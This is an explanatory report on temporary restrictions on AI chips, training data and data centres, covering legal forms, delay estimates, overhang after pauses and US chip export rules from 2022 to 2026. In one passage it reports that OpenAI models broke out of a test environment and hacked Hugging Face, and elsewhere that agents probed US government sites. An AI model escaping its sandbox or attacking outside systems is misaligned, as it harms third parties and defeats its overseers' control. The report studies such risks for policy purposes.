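# Temporary Restrictions on Chips, Data and Data Centres Used to Develop AI

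## What can be restricted, by whom and for how long

An input restriction limits access to something developers need to build AI, such as advanced chips, training data or permission to build a data centre. It does not regulate the finished model or its use. States already restrict the inputs to other dangerous technologies. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers precursors as well as the weapons themselves, and governments control the sale of nuclear material. Restrictions on AI inputs date mostly from October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organisations. Since then, data protection authorities have ordered companies to stop training on personal data, and some state and local governments have suspended permits for data centres. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, paused parts of their own training.

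Most of these measures count as temporary, but that term covers both a two-week pause and chip rules that have been in force for four years, with many changes.

### What goes into a model

Developers build a model from compute, data and methods. Compute is the calculating capacity of chips, or the number of operations a developer uses to train or run a model. Data is the text, images and other material that training uses to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Methods, which much of the literature calls algorithms, are the design of the network and the procedure for training it. People develop the methods and do much of the work on the data.

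Compute has grown the most visibly of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold rise over 13 years. Chips improved much more slowly, so developers made up the difference by buying more of them.

Training produces a model from data, and inference is running the finished model. One training run takes far more compute than one answer to one user, but answering a billion users also takes a lot. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and about half for inference. A developer short of chips therefore has to choose between building its next model and serving its customers. A ban on using certain data affects only training, so a model that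 a company trained before the ban goes on working. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that once a dangerous model exists, limits on training come too late and a government would have to restrict inference.

Most product law applies only once there is a product. Sastry and colleagues argue for acting earlier, on the inputs, because a single copy of a model runs on modest hardware, so nobody can reliably find every copy, and because thieves can steal weights from a company that never released them. Some harms also spread beyond the place where the model runs, as when a user asks a model to design a pathogen and shares the design. Sastry and colleagues concede that the quantity of compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, that some specialised systems are dangerous without much of it, and that a licensing regime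 could shut out smaller competitors or concentrate power in the state and a few companies. The case for acting on inputs seems strongest for harms that no court could repair afterwards, but it is weak for ordinary defects.

### What makes an input controllable

Whether a government can withhold an input in practice depends on how easily outsiders can detect it, whether its holder can exclude others from it, how well it can be measured, and how concentrated its supply is. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four. They rate data low on detectability and concentration of supply, and algorithms low on detectability and excludability. These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, but the physical facts behind them are well established.

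Chips are physical, so only one developer can use a given chip's capacity at a time, and whoever holds the chip can cut off a user by disconnecting the machine. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and sits in a building that needs permits and a power allocation. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's whole fleet at 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Most sites of this kind are visible in satellite images, but the images do not show which model is running there, or whether the machines are doing AI work at all.

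Outsiders can also estimate chip numbers. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s that would do the same work. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's total had passed 15 million by January 2026, based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Estimates for a single company are much less certain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million. Such estimates are good enough to follow a trend, but checking whether a company had kept under a cap would require its internal records.

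The supply chain for advanced chips depends on a few companies. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does about 90 per cent of advanced chip fabrication, and MacroPolo counts three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of that memory and of the main advanced packaging process in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies, the processor part of a chip. A limit on memory or packaging would therefore affect almost only AI, whereas a limit on advanced fabrication would mostly affect other products. Ownership of finished chips is also concentrated. Five American companies held 71 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI tracks at the end of 2025, and OpenAI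 and Anthropic rent most of what they use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the concentration of chipmaking is temporary, and may last only about as long as it takes to develop and deploy the hardware needed to verify a treaty.

Data has almost none of these properties. Anyone who holds a file can copy it at practically no cost, and deleting the original leaves the copies intact. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, however, that making a collection usable takes continuing selection and cleaning, work that somebody can withhold.

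Data also has substitutes. Since 2023 a growing number of publishers have told AI companies not to crawl their sites. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained on a large web collection with one trained on the same collection minus every page whose owner had opted out by January 2025. The filter removed 8 per cent of the text. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5 per cent and the model trained on the filtered data averaged 42.8. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6. Other sites had republished much of the missing material, so the share of documents containing a long verbatim match with *New York Times* text fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent.

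Both models were small, with 1.5 billion weights. They each scored 32 per cent on MMLU, a four-choice exam where guessing gives 25 per cent, so there was little room for a loss to show. The same work did find that blocking pages made a noticeable difference in medicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the good material. Withholding a scarce, specialised source may therefore have more effect than withholding one general source, which achieves little.

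Methods are even harder to restrict, because they are ideas. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Research on new methods also doesn't always need a conspicuous amount of hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an investigation which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s, which is one server. Scher knows of no way to find every such machine in the world. It helps regulators that many ideas which work in small experiments fail at scale, so researchers who want to push the frontier eventually need large clusters.

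Few people can advance the frontier of AI, and Scher estimates their overall number in the tens of thousands. Because democracies protect freedom of thought and association, they can do little to limit the supply of researchers beyond measures such as visas. Researchers can withhold their own labour, as Google employees did in protest against Project Maven, a military contract. But AI systems now do a growing share of the research, and they can be copied as easily as any other file. Rules on who may use a new model for AI research are therefore becoming input restrictions too.

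The inputs can also partly replace one another. For example, better methods (algorithmic progress) let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Scher concludes that a lasting halt would have to cover compute, data and methods together. A government that wants only a delay does not need to restrict all three.

### The legal forms

An export licence is government permission for a particular shipment. Where one is required, the seller must apply before shipping, and the government can approve, refuse or attach conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. It defines the controlled chips by technical thresholds, which it has revised several times since 2022. Export licensing suits inputs that cross borders and come from few suppliers, and a country can impose it without the consent of the country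 it targets.

A regulator can issue an interim order to stop an activity while it investigates. Brazil's data protection authority issued one to Meta in 2024 over training on personal data. The regulator needs a legal ground, usually a suspected breach and a risk of harm before the investigation ends, but does not need to show that the data is scarce or the model dangerous.

A moratorium suspends an activity, or new permits for it, usually for a stated period. Governments that control land use, electricity or environmental approval can impose one on data centres, as in New York. Their powers stop at the state or county boundary, so a developer can build elsewhere.

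Companies can pause development voluntarily, without a law. After an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models. But a company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment. Anthropic once committed in its safety policy to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models, but removed that commitment in February 2026, as PC Gamer reported. Nine months later it delayed a training run anyway, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that only law could secure compliance across the industry, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The signatories of a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) proposed an intermediate option, a framework for pacing development that the laboratories would negotiate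 jointly and outsiders could verify. They did not regard it as a replacement for government action.

A treaty would bind states, which would then bind their companies. Scher works from a 2025 draft agreement that combines chip controls with restrictions on research, and most of the difficulty is in how each side could verify the other's compliance. No such treaty is in force. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers, but Trump told reporters that the United States would not be “putting on brakes”, Arab News reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

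### Three kinds of temporary

Some restrictions have a fixed end date. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, and a law can carry a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Everyone can plan around a fixed date, but the restriction ends then even if the work it was meant to allow time for is unfinished, and a rival or a developer may just wait for it to end.

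Other restrictions end when someone meets a condition. During the two-week pause, OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September the company paused again and promised to resume only when “confident” of additional safeguards. A condition ties the delay to its purpose, but someone must decide whether it has been met, and here that was OpenAI, the company that wanted to resume. In November Anthropic combined a date with a condition. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and would extend the delay if progress on safety and security fell short, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

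Interim rules often have no expiry date. An interim order lasts until the regulator lifts it, replaces it with a final decision or loses in court. The American chip rules of October 2022 were an “interim final rule”, so they took effect at once, while the agency was still inviting comments, and had no expiry date. Such a rule is temporary only in that the authority expects to revisit it, and nothing forces the authority to do so soon.

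### Four aims

The same measure can succeed by one standard and fail by another, so it matters what its makers wanted.

The United States imposed chip controls to slow a rival, above all in military technology. The way to judge these controls is to compare the gap between the two countries' capabilities with what it would have been without them. A restriction can succeed by this measure without making anyone's AI safer.

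A delay can also give people time to write rules or do safety work, and its value then depends on how they use that time. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for part of the lost time.

A regulator typically issues an interim order to stop suspected unlawful conduct during an investigation. The order should therefore be judged by whether the conduct stopped and whether the final decision could still protect people's rights, not by whether AI development slowed. A late decision may not protect those rights, because a company cannot easily remove personal data from a finished model.

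The last aim is to keep the option of restraint later. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, Pacing the Frontier, asking Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time (Fortune, 2026). They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing alone. Barnett and colleagues note that tracking chips gets harder the longer governments wait. This aim would be met if a government that decided on a halt could carry it out, which nobody can observe until a government tries.

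| Input | Who can withhold it | Usual legal form | How it ends | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Governments with power over chipmakers and their suppliers | Export licence requirement | No set date; the government revises it | Slowing a rival |
| Personal data | Data protection authorities | Interim order | A final decision, or changes by the company | Stopping suspected unlawful conduct |
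| Hazardous biological data | Developers, data holders, governments | Voluntary exclusion or access rules | Usually no set date | Buying time for safeguards |
| Data-centre sites and power | State and local governments | Permit moratorium | Usually a fixed date | Buying time for rules |
| Large training runs | The developer | Voluntary pause | A date, a condition or both | Buying time for safety work |
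| Chips and research worldwide | States acting together | Treaty | A condition, such as proof of safety | Buying time for safety work |

The aims can conflict, because restrictions that slow a rival now can reduce the ability to restrain it later. Some critics of the chip controls, cited by Sastry and colleagues, think Washington acted too early. They argue that cutting China off gave Chinese companies a reason to build their own supply chain, and that once China makes its own chips, the United States can no longer restrict its access to them. Others reply that China had begun working towards its own supply chain long before 2022.

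## How much time a restriction can buy

Whether Washington acted too early depends partly on how long chip limits can delay AI development, and the same is true of restrictions on other inputs. A simple model gives a rough estimate of the delay from chip limits, using only the size of the chip shortfall and the speed at which better methods make up for it.

### From a shortfall to a delay

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose that training a model with some capability takes C operations today, and that a restriction leaves a developer with only C/k. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, then after t years each operation does the work of g^t operations today. The developer reaches the capability once g^t equals k, so

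delay in years = ln k / ln g,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If a restriction leaves a developer with a tenth of the compute it needs (k = 10), the delay depends on how fast methods improve. It is 2.1 years if they improve threefold a year, 1.0 years if tenfold, and 0.56 years if sixtyfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 for published estimates of this rate, so the same restriction might delay the developer by two years or by half a year. Cutting the developer to a hundredth of the compute it needs only doubles the delay.

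Legal ceilings become less effective in the same way. If a government forbids training runs above a set number of operations and g is 3, it has to cut the ceiling to a third each year to keep forbidding equally capable models. Barnett expects that a dangerous model could eventually be trained on small clusters that nobody monitors, and that a ceiling would be useless if one consumer graphics card were enough.

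The formula assumes that the developer's compute stays constant. If it grows c-fold a year, the delay becomes ln k / (ln g + ln c). Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. When g is 3, a developer that starts with a tenth of the compute it needs waits 2.1 years if its compute is frozen and 1.1 years if it grows at that rate. A freeze therefore delays the developer about twice as long as a rule that leaves it equally far behind but lets its compute grow.

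### How fast methods improve

How much time a restriction can buy depends almost entirely on g, and nobody knows its value well. The most cited estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the prices customers pay to estimate g at about 3 for inference. It found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year, then removed the effects of cheaper hardware and of competition between sellers.

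The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025). Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher fitted a line to the least compute that had reached it by each date. The median improvement across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Estimates for single levels ranged from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. A commenter suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training had driven the result. When Scher left them out, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Scher's overall guess was 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

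Some of this disagreement is about what g measures. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has first reached it. Followers know that the capability is achievable, and they can train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Progress at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy, could well be slower. The catch-up figure seems right for a restriction on a rival that is chasing a leader, and at Scher's median a tenfold compute shortfall lasts ten months. If a worldwide cap leaves nobody ahead to copy, the frontier figure applies instead, and the same shortfall could last two years or more.

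The data are also thin. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the top. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the yearly improvement would be an absurd 200 million-fold or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for models that matched older ones with less compute and found yearly gains from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but it calls the method quite unreliable. Statistical models avoid some of this noise but need strong assumptions, such as that every company has equally good methods at any given date. Ho concedes that relaxing that assumption could make the growth rate in one of his own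 papers as much as nine times slower. His best guess is still a 10-fold gain per year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

A more basic problem is that g may depend on how much compute the developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. At small scale, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten. Much of the rest came from changes that help more as compute increases, above all the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. According to Epoch AI, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. On that trend, a developer with a tenth of the compute gets a little over a third of the gain from switching to the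 transformer.

Innovations that helped equally at every scale came to only about 2.6-fold over the whole period, or 9 per cent a year. If a restricted developer could use only those, a tenfold shortfall would last 26 years. That is far too long to be a realistic forecast, because a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips still works at large scale and still uses transformers. The experiments were also tiny, and the researchers extrapolated their results across five orders of magnitude to reach the size of real models. Even so, the results imply that the simple formula probably understates the delay for developers with very few chips.

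Better data may account for much of g as well. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates g at only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed, which would lengthen the delay at k = 10 to 4.9 years. A government should not count on that longer delay, because a chip restriction does little to stop a developer from buying better data or distilling it from a rival's model.

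Researchers also need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that estimates of the returns to AI research come from years in which compute grew fast, so the effects of research and compute are hard to separate. Nobody has observed the whole industry working with a fixed stock of chips. Fewer experiments should lower g, unless AI systems take over the research. Barnett expects that models able to do this would speed up algorithmic progress through inference alone, so there would be no large training run for a government to stop.

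### Leaks and stockpiles

Some chips still reach the restricted developer through diversion, the movement of controlled chips to buyers barred from having them. Let m be the share of the compute the developer wanted that arrives this way. The developer then has 1/k + m of the compute it wanted, so k in the formula becomes 1/(1/k + m). With k = 10 and m = 0.1, it has a fifth of that compute instead of a tenth, and when g is 3, the delay falls from 2.1 to 1.5 years. Remote access, renting chips in someone else's data centre, also adds to m unless the rules cover it.

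| Compute the restriction leaves | Leakage | Delay at g = 3 | Delay at g = 10 | Delay at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | None | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.56 years |
| One tenth | 10 per cent | 1.5 years | 0.70 years | 0.39 years |
| One hundredth | None | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| One hundredth | 10 per cent | 2.0 years | 0.96 years | 0.54 years |

Leakage reduces the time gained most when the rules are strict. If a share m of the wanted compute gets through, even a total ban can delay development by at most ln(1/m) / ln g years, which is 2.1 years when m = 0.1 and g = 3. A government with strict rules and this much leakage gains more from enforcement than from a lower legal limit, although m is hard to measure because smuggled sales go unreported.

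Buyers can also stock up before a ban begins. Barnett warns that states which expect a worldwide prohibition might hoard chips to keep computing power that nobody monitors, and that chips already in military data centres might never be inspected. This is a possibility rather than a documented case. A hoard that raises a developer's computing power from a tenth to a fifth of what it needs shortens the delay as much as 10 per cent leakage does, but a hoard does not grow. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. If that continues, a three-year-old hoard has about a quarter of the computing power of the same number of new chips. Its owner can still reach a fixed capability, but will fall behind anyone who can buy new chips. Rules that take effect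 at once, as the American ones did in October 2022, leave less time for hoarding than rules that a legislature debates for a year.

### The lag behind an unrestricted leader

A government that wants to slow a rival cares more about how far behind the rival stays than about when it reaches a fixed capability. If the leader has r times the follower's effective compute, and the leader's effective compute grows G-fold a year, the lag is ln r / ln G years, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level.

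G is larger than g because it includes the growth of the leader's compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that growth at about fivefold a year for the largest training runs and efficiency gains at two- to sixfold. Multiplied together, these give a G of 10 to 30. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places tenfold a year at the lower end of published estimates. Epoch AI finds that spending on compute is also growing, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

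The ratio r is harder to establish because it combines chips and methods. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses a scenario in which the United States holds 80 per cent of the world's compute and China 8 per cent. If their methods are equally good, r is 10, and China's lag is one year if G is 10 and eight months if G is 30. If China's methods were half as efficient, the lag would be about 16 or 11 months. These lags are calculated from assumptions, so measuring how far behind Chinese models actually are requires comparing the models themselves.

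Changes in the rules can greatly alter r. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a recent easing of the American controls could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. For two developers with equal numbers of chips and equally good methods, at G = 10, the lag would shrink from about 16 months to under seven. In practice, a buyer can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which takes more money and electricity.

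A delay eventually ends, but a lag lasts as long as the ratio does, so a restricted country may reach one capability after another and still be a year late to each. If its stock of chips is frozen while the leader's grows, the lag lengthens. A restriction can therefore keep a rival behind even if it doesn't keep a dangerous capability out of the rival's hands for long.

If the leader stopped, a follower could need longer than its current lag to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a follower six months behind initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from methods that spread from the leader. This source runs out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that halts. Gan chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

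### The jump when a restriction ends

If a pause bars training but lets chip factories keep working, developers will have far more compute when it ends than when it began. Much of the literature calls this an overhang. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes the worry that hardware would keep improving during the pause, and that progress would then come in one giant jump instead of gradual steps that leave room for finding mistakes.

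If compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year during a two-year pause, developers will have 6.8 times as much when it ends. Suppose that methods normally improve threefold a year but do not improve during the pause, and that developers can use all the new chips immediately. By the formulas, the extra compute is then worth about 11 months of ordinary progress, so developers would make up nearly half of the delay as soon as the pause ends. If research on methods also continued as before, they could make up the full two years.

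The jump could also come early if somebody cheats. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months during the pause, so the time a secret project would need to catch the halted leader shrinks from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months by month 24. The gap in capability is the same at both dates, but the other side has about half as long to react.

Forethought gives the most alarming analysis. It examines Plan A, a deal between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The deal would halt software progress from about 2030, just before AI systems could take over AI research and begin to speed up their own improvement. Compute would keep growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes self-improvement about five times faster. At that rate, self-improvement that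 would have taken a year would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Plan A relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats, but Forethought doubts that either side would do so.

History gives little reason to expect a jump. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a technology that paused for outside reasons and then caught up because its inputs had improved. The nearest case was the land speed record. It hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, while jet engines went to the war and then to the aircraft industry, and then rose very fast for two years once drivers could put jet engines in cars. Even then it did not quite return to the old trend. Similarly, advocates of nuclear power think lighter regulation could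 bring construction costs back to 1960s levels, but they do not expect the millionfold fall that the old trend would imply by now.

The same search suggests reasons for the pattern. Some restrictions usually remain after a ban ends. Biologists stopped experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and later resumed them under strict guidelines. During a ban, investors and students also move to other fields, and demand for the input falls, so the input improves more slowly. The point about demand looks weaker for AI than it did in 2023, because a pause on training alone would leave demand for inference in place.

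AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a jump requires both that the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it, and that developers can then catch up to where they would have been. AI Impacts thinks they would catch up only partly, because a very large training run goes better for a team that has recently done a slightly smaller one, and because revenue and AI tools from each generation help to build the next. That seems right for a pause of several years. After a few months, teams and data centres would still be in place, and it is easier to imagine developers catching up almost fully.

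A jump can make a pause less useful without making it harmful, and *Against “argument from overhang risk”* says that people often fail to specify which they mean. In the two-year example, developers still end up about 13 months behind where they would have been without the pause. The pause would do harm only if the months lost at the end were worth more than the months gained, which they might be. AI Impacts argues that safety work is most productive close to dangerous capabilities, when researchers have stronger models to study, and a jump would shorten that period. There may also be more competitors by then. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* raises the possibility that a moratorium would leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it lifts.

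Governments can shrink the jump in compute by raising the ceiling in steps, which releases the extra compute slowly. A regulator can also direct where it goes. Gan (2026) calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that if compute quadruples in a year, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the difference for safety research.

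A more drastic remedy is to stop making the chips. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on the production of new AI chips. They think rival states could easily verify it because the factories are few, large and fragile. In 2025 they cited forecasts that AI compute would grow tenfold within two years, so such a moratorium loses much of its effect with each year that governments wait. Forethought also leans towards freezing hardware while letting methods advance slowly, partly because a government can add chips later far more easily than it can destroy data centres that companies depend on. But new methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and when they leak, g rises for everyone.

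### Why data follows a different rule

A scaling law puts numbers on the difference between losing some general text and losing a scarce, specialised source. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for the error a model makes in predicting text:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. Researchers call the formula Chinchilla, after the team's model.

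Removing a tenth of the text at random multiplies the last term, the data term, by 0.9^−0.28, which is a rise of about 3 per cent. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, that term was about 0.16 out of a total error of 1.94, so the total rises by only a quarter of one per cent. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the fit in 2024, found it faulty and put the exponent nearer 0.37, which brings the rise in the data term only to about 4 per cent. Training on a tenth less text delays progress roughly as much as having a tenth less compute, and at g = 3 better methods make that up in about five weeks.

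The law is out of date because it does not describe reinforcement learning or text written by other models, both of which current developers use heavily. It also averages over all text, so it can hide the loss of a particular skill. If a subject makes up one ten-thousandth of the text, doubling the model's error on that subject would raise the average by only about 0.01 per cent.

If the same exponent held within a single subject, which is a rough assumption, losing 99 per cent of the subject's material would multiply its data term by 3.6. If all the material were removed, the formula would have no finite value, and the model would have only what it could infer from neighbouring subjects. For a skill that depends on one collection of laboratory measurements, that may be nothing useful. Developers have begun to test this possibility by filtering biological texts out of training data. Where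 a model can infer nothing useful, the restriction lasts until somebody leaks the collection or repeats the measurements, and better training methods do little to shorten it.

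## The US chip limits and how they changed from 2022 to 2026

A Chinese developer's compute shortfall depends largely on which chips the United States lets it buy or rent. The US government has changed these rules nearly every year since October 2022. In Donald Trump's second term, it has both tightened and loosened them, sometimes within a few months.

### How BIS draws the line

BIS starts with the chip. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so

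TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The chip processes 16-bit numbers half as fast as 8-bit ones, but each number is twice as long, so the TPP is the same. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also the same. Since late 2023 the main threshold for data-centre chips has been a TPP of 4,800. A buyer could combine many weaker chips, so BIS also controls some of those with a high performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip).

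TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processor. Inference depends heavily on this rate because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token the model generates. Two chips with the same TPP can therefore differ widely in how many users they can serve. In January 2026 BIS set a bandwidth ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes a second for chips that qualify for more lenient treatment.

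Whether a chip above the thresholds needs a licence depends on where it is going and who owns the buyer. China, including Hong Kong, belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS treats Macau the same way. A company anywhere in the world counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Beijing firm cannot get round the limit by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. Many of the chips never enter the United States because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. BIS controls those through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

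The last test is what the chips are for. Since November 2026 a supplier has needed a licence to ship chips to any foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with Chinese parents. BIS adds up the TPP of the chips those customers can use, so the threshold comes to

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s (Investing News Network, 2026). A cluster of that size draws about one megawatt. Running at 40 per cent of its top 8-bit speed, it would need more than five years to complete 10^26 operations, a figure BIS once used to identify the most advanced models. A Chinese customer that stays under the threshold can run a modest product or test ideas on rented chips, but it cannot train a model requiring that much computation at one site in a useful time.

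### October 2022 and October 2023

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei, by putting them on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need licences for many American goods. Companies could avoid these restrictions by restructuring. For example, Huawei sold its phone business Honor in 2020, and BIS did not add Honor to the list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

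In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of the most advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to all of China. It said it aimed to preserve the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of competing capabilities, above all in defence and intelligence. Officials pointed to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which uses commercial technology for military purposes. A ban on military buyers alone does little if chips sold to private companies may end up serving the army. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to* describes the restrictions as the biggest change in decades to American policy on technology exports to China.

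The rule covered chips that combined high processing performance with links to other chips of 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut the link speed of its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Slower links make it harder to train one model across thousands of chips, but the processors were as fast as before. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800.

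A year later BIS replaced the link-speed test with limits based on TPP and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Reuters reports that the change was meant to stop companies from designing chips to fall just below the thresholds. BIS also extended the licence requirement to countries in the Middle East and to companies outside China with Chinese parent companies, to prevent purchases through third countries.

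Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP is about 2,370, 15 per cent of an H100's, but it has fast high-bandwidth memory, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as optimised for inference. The service counts such chips as workarounds, though their sale was legal. That term seems right for the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good as the originals. It fits the H20 less clearly, because the rule had removed most of the chip's value for training, though China could still use it to run finished models. Whether the rule failed depends on whether Washington wanted to restrict inference as well as training, and at the time it had not set a limit aimed at inference.

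In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. By then Chinese buyers had learned to expect new rules. The Congressional Research Service points out that BIS takes time to develop its controls, which gives buyers warning, and that BIS has sometimes issued general licences that let sales continue for a while afterwards. Chinese competition law may also have helped buyers stockpile. When China approved an acquisition by Nvidia in 2020, it required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

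### The worldwide rule of January 2025

The Biden administration issued its last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. Until then BIS had mainly controlled sales to China and to countries it worried about. The new rule would have required licences worldwide, with exemptions for allies, to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips or computing power through third countries.

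The rule put countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners needed no licences. Most other countries could have imported chips through a programme for approved data centres, which capped the total computing power each company could place in each country. China, Russia, North Korea and others faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS refuses applications unless there is a strong reason to approve them. The rule would also have restricted Chinese use of cloud computing and controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

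BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule and write a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime it was unclear which of the older restrictions still applied.

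### The H20 stop and its reversal

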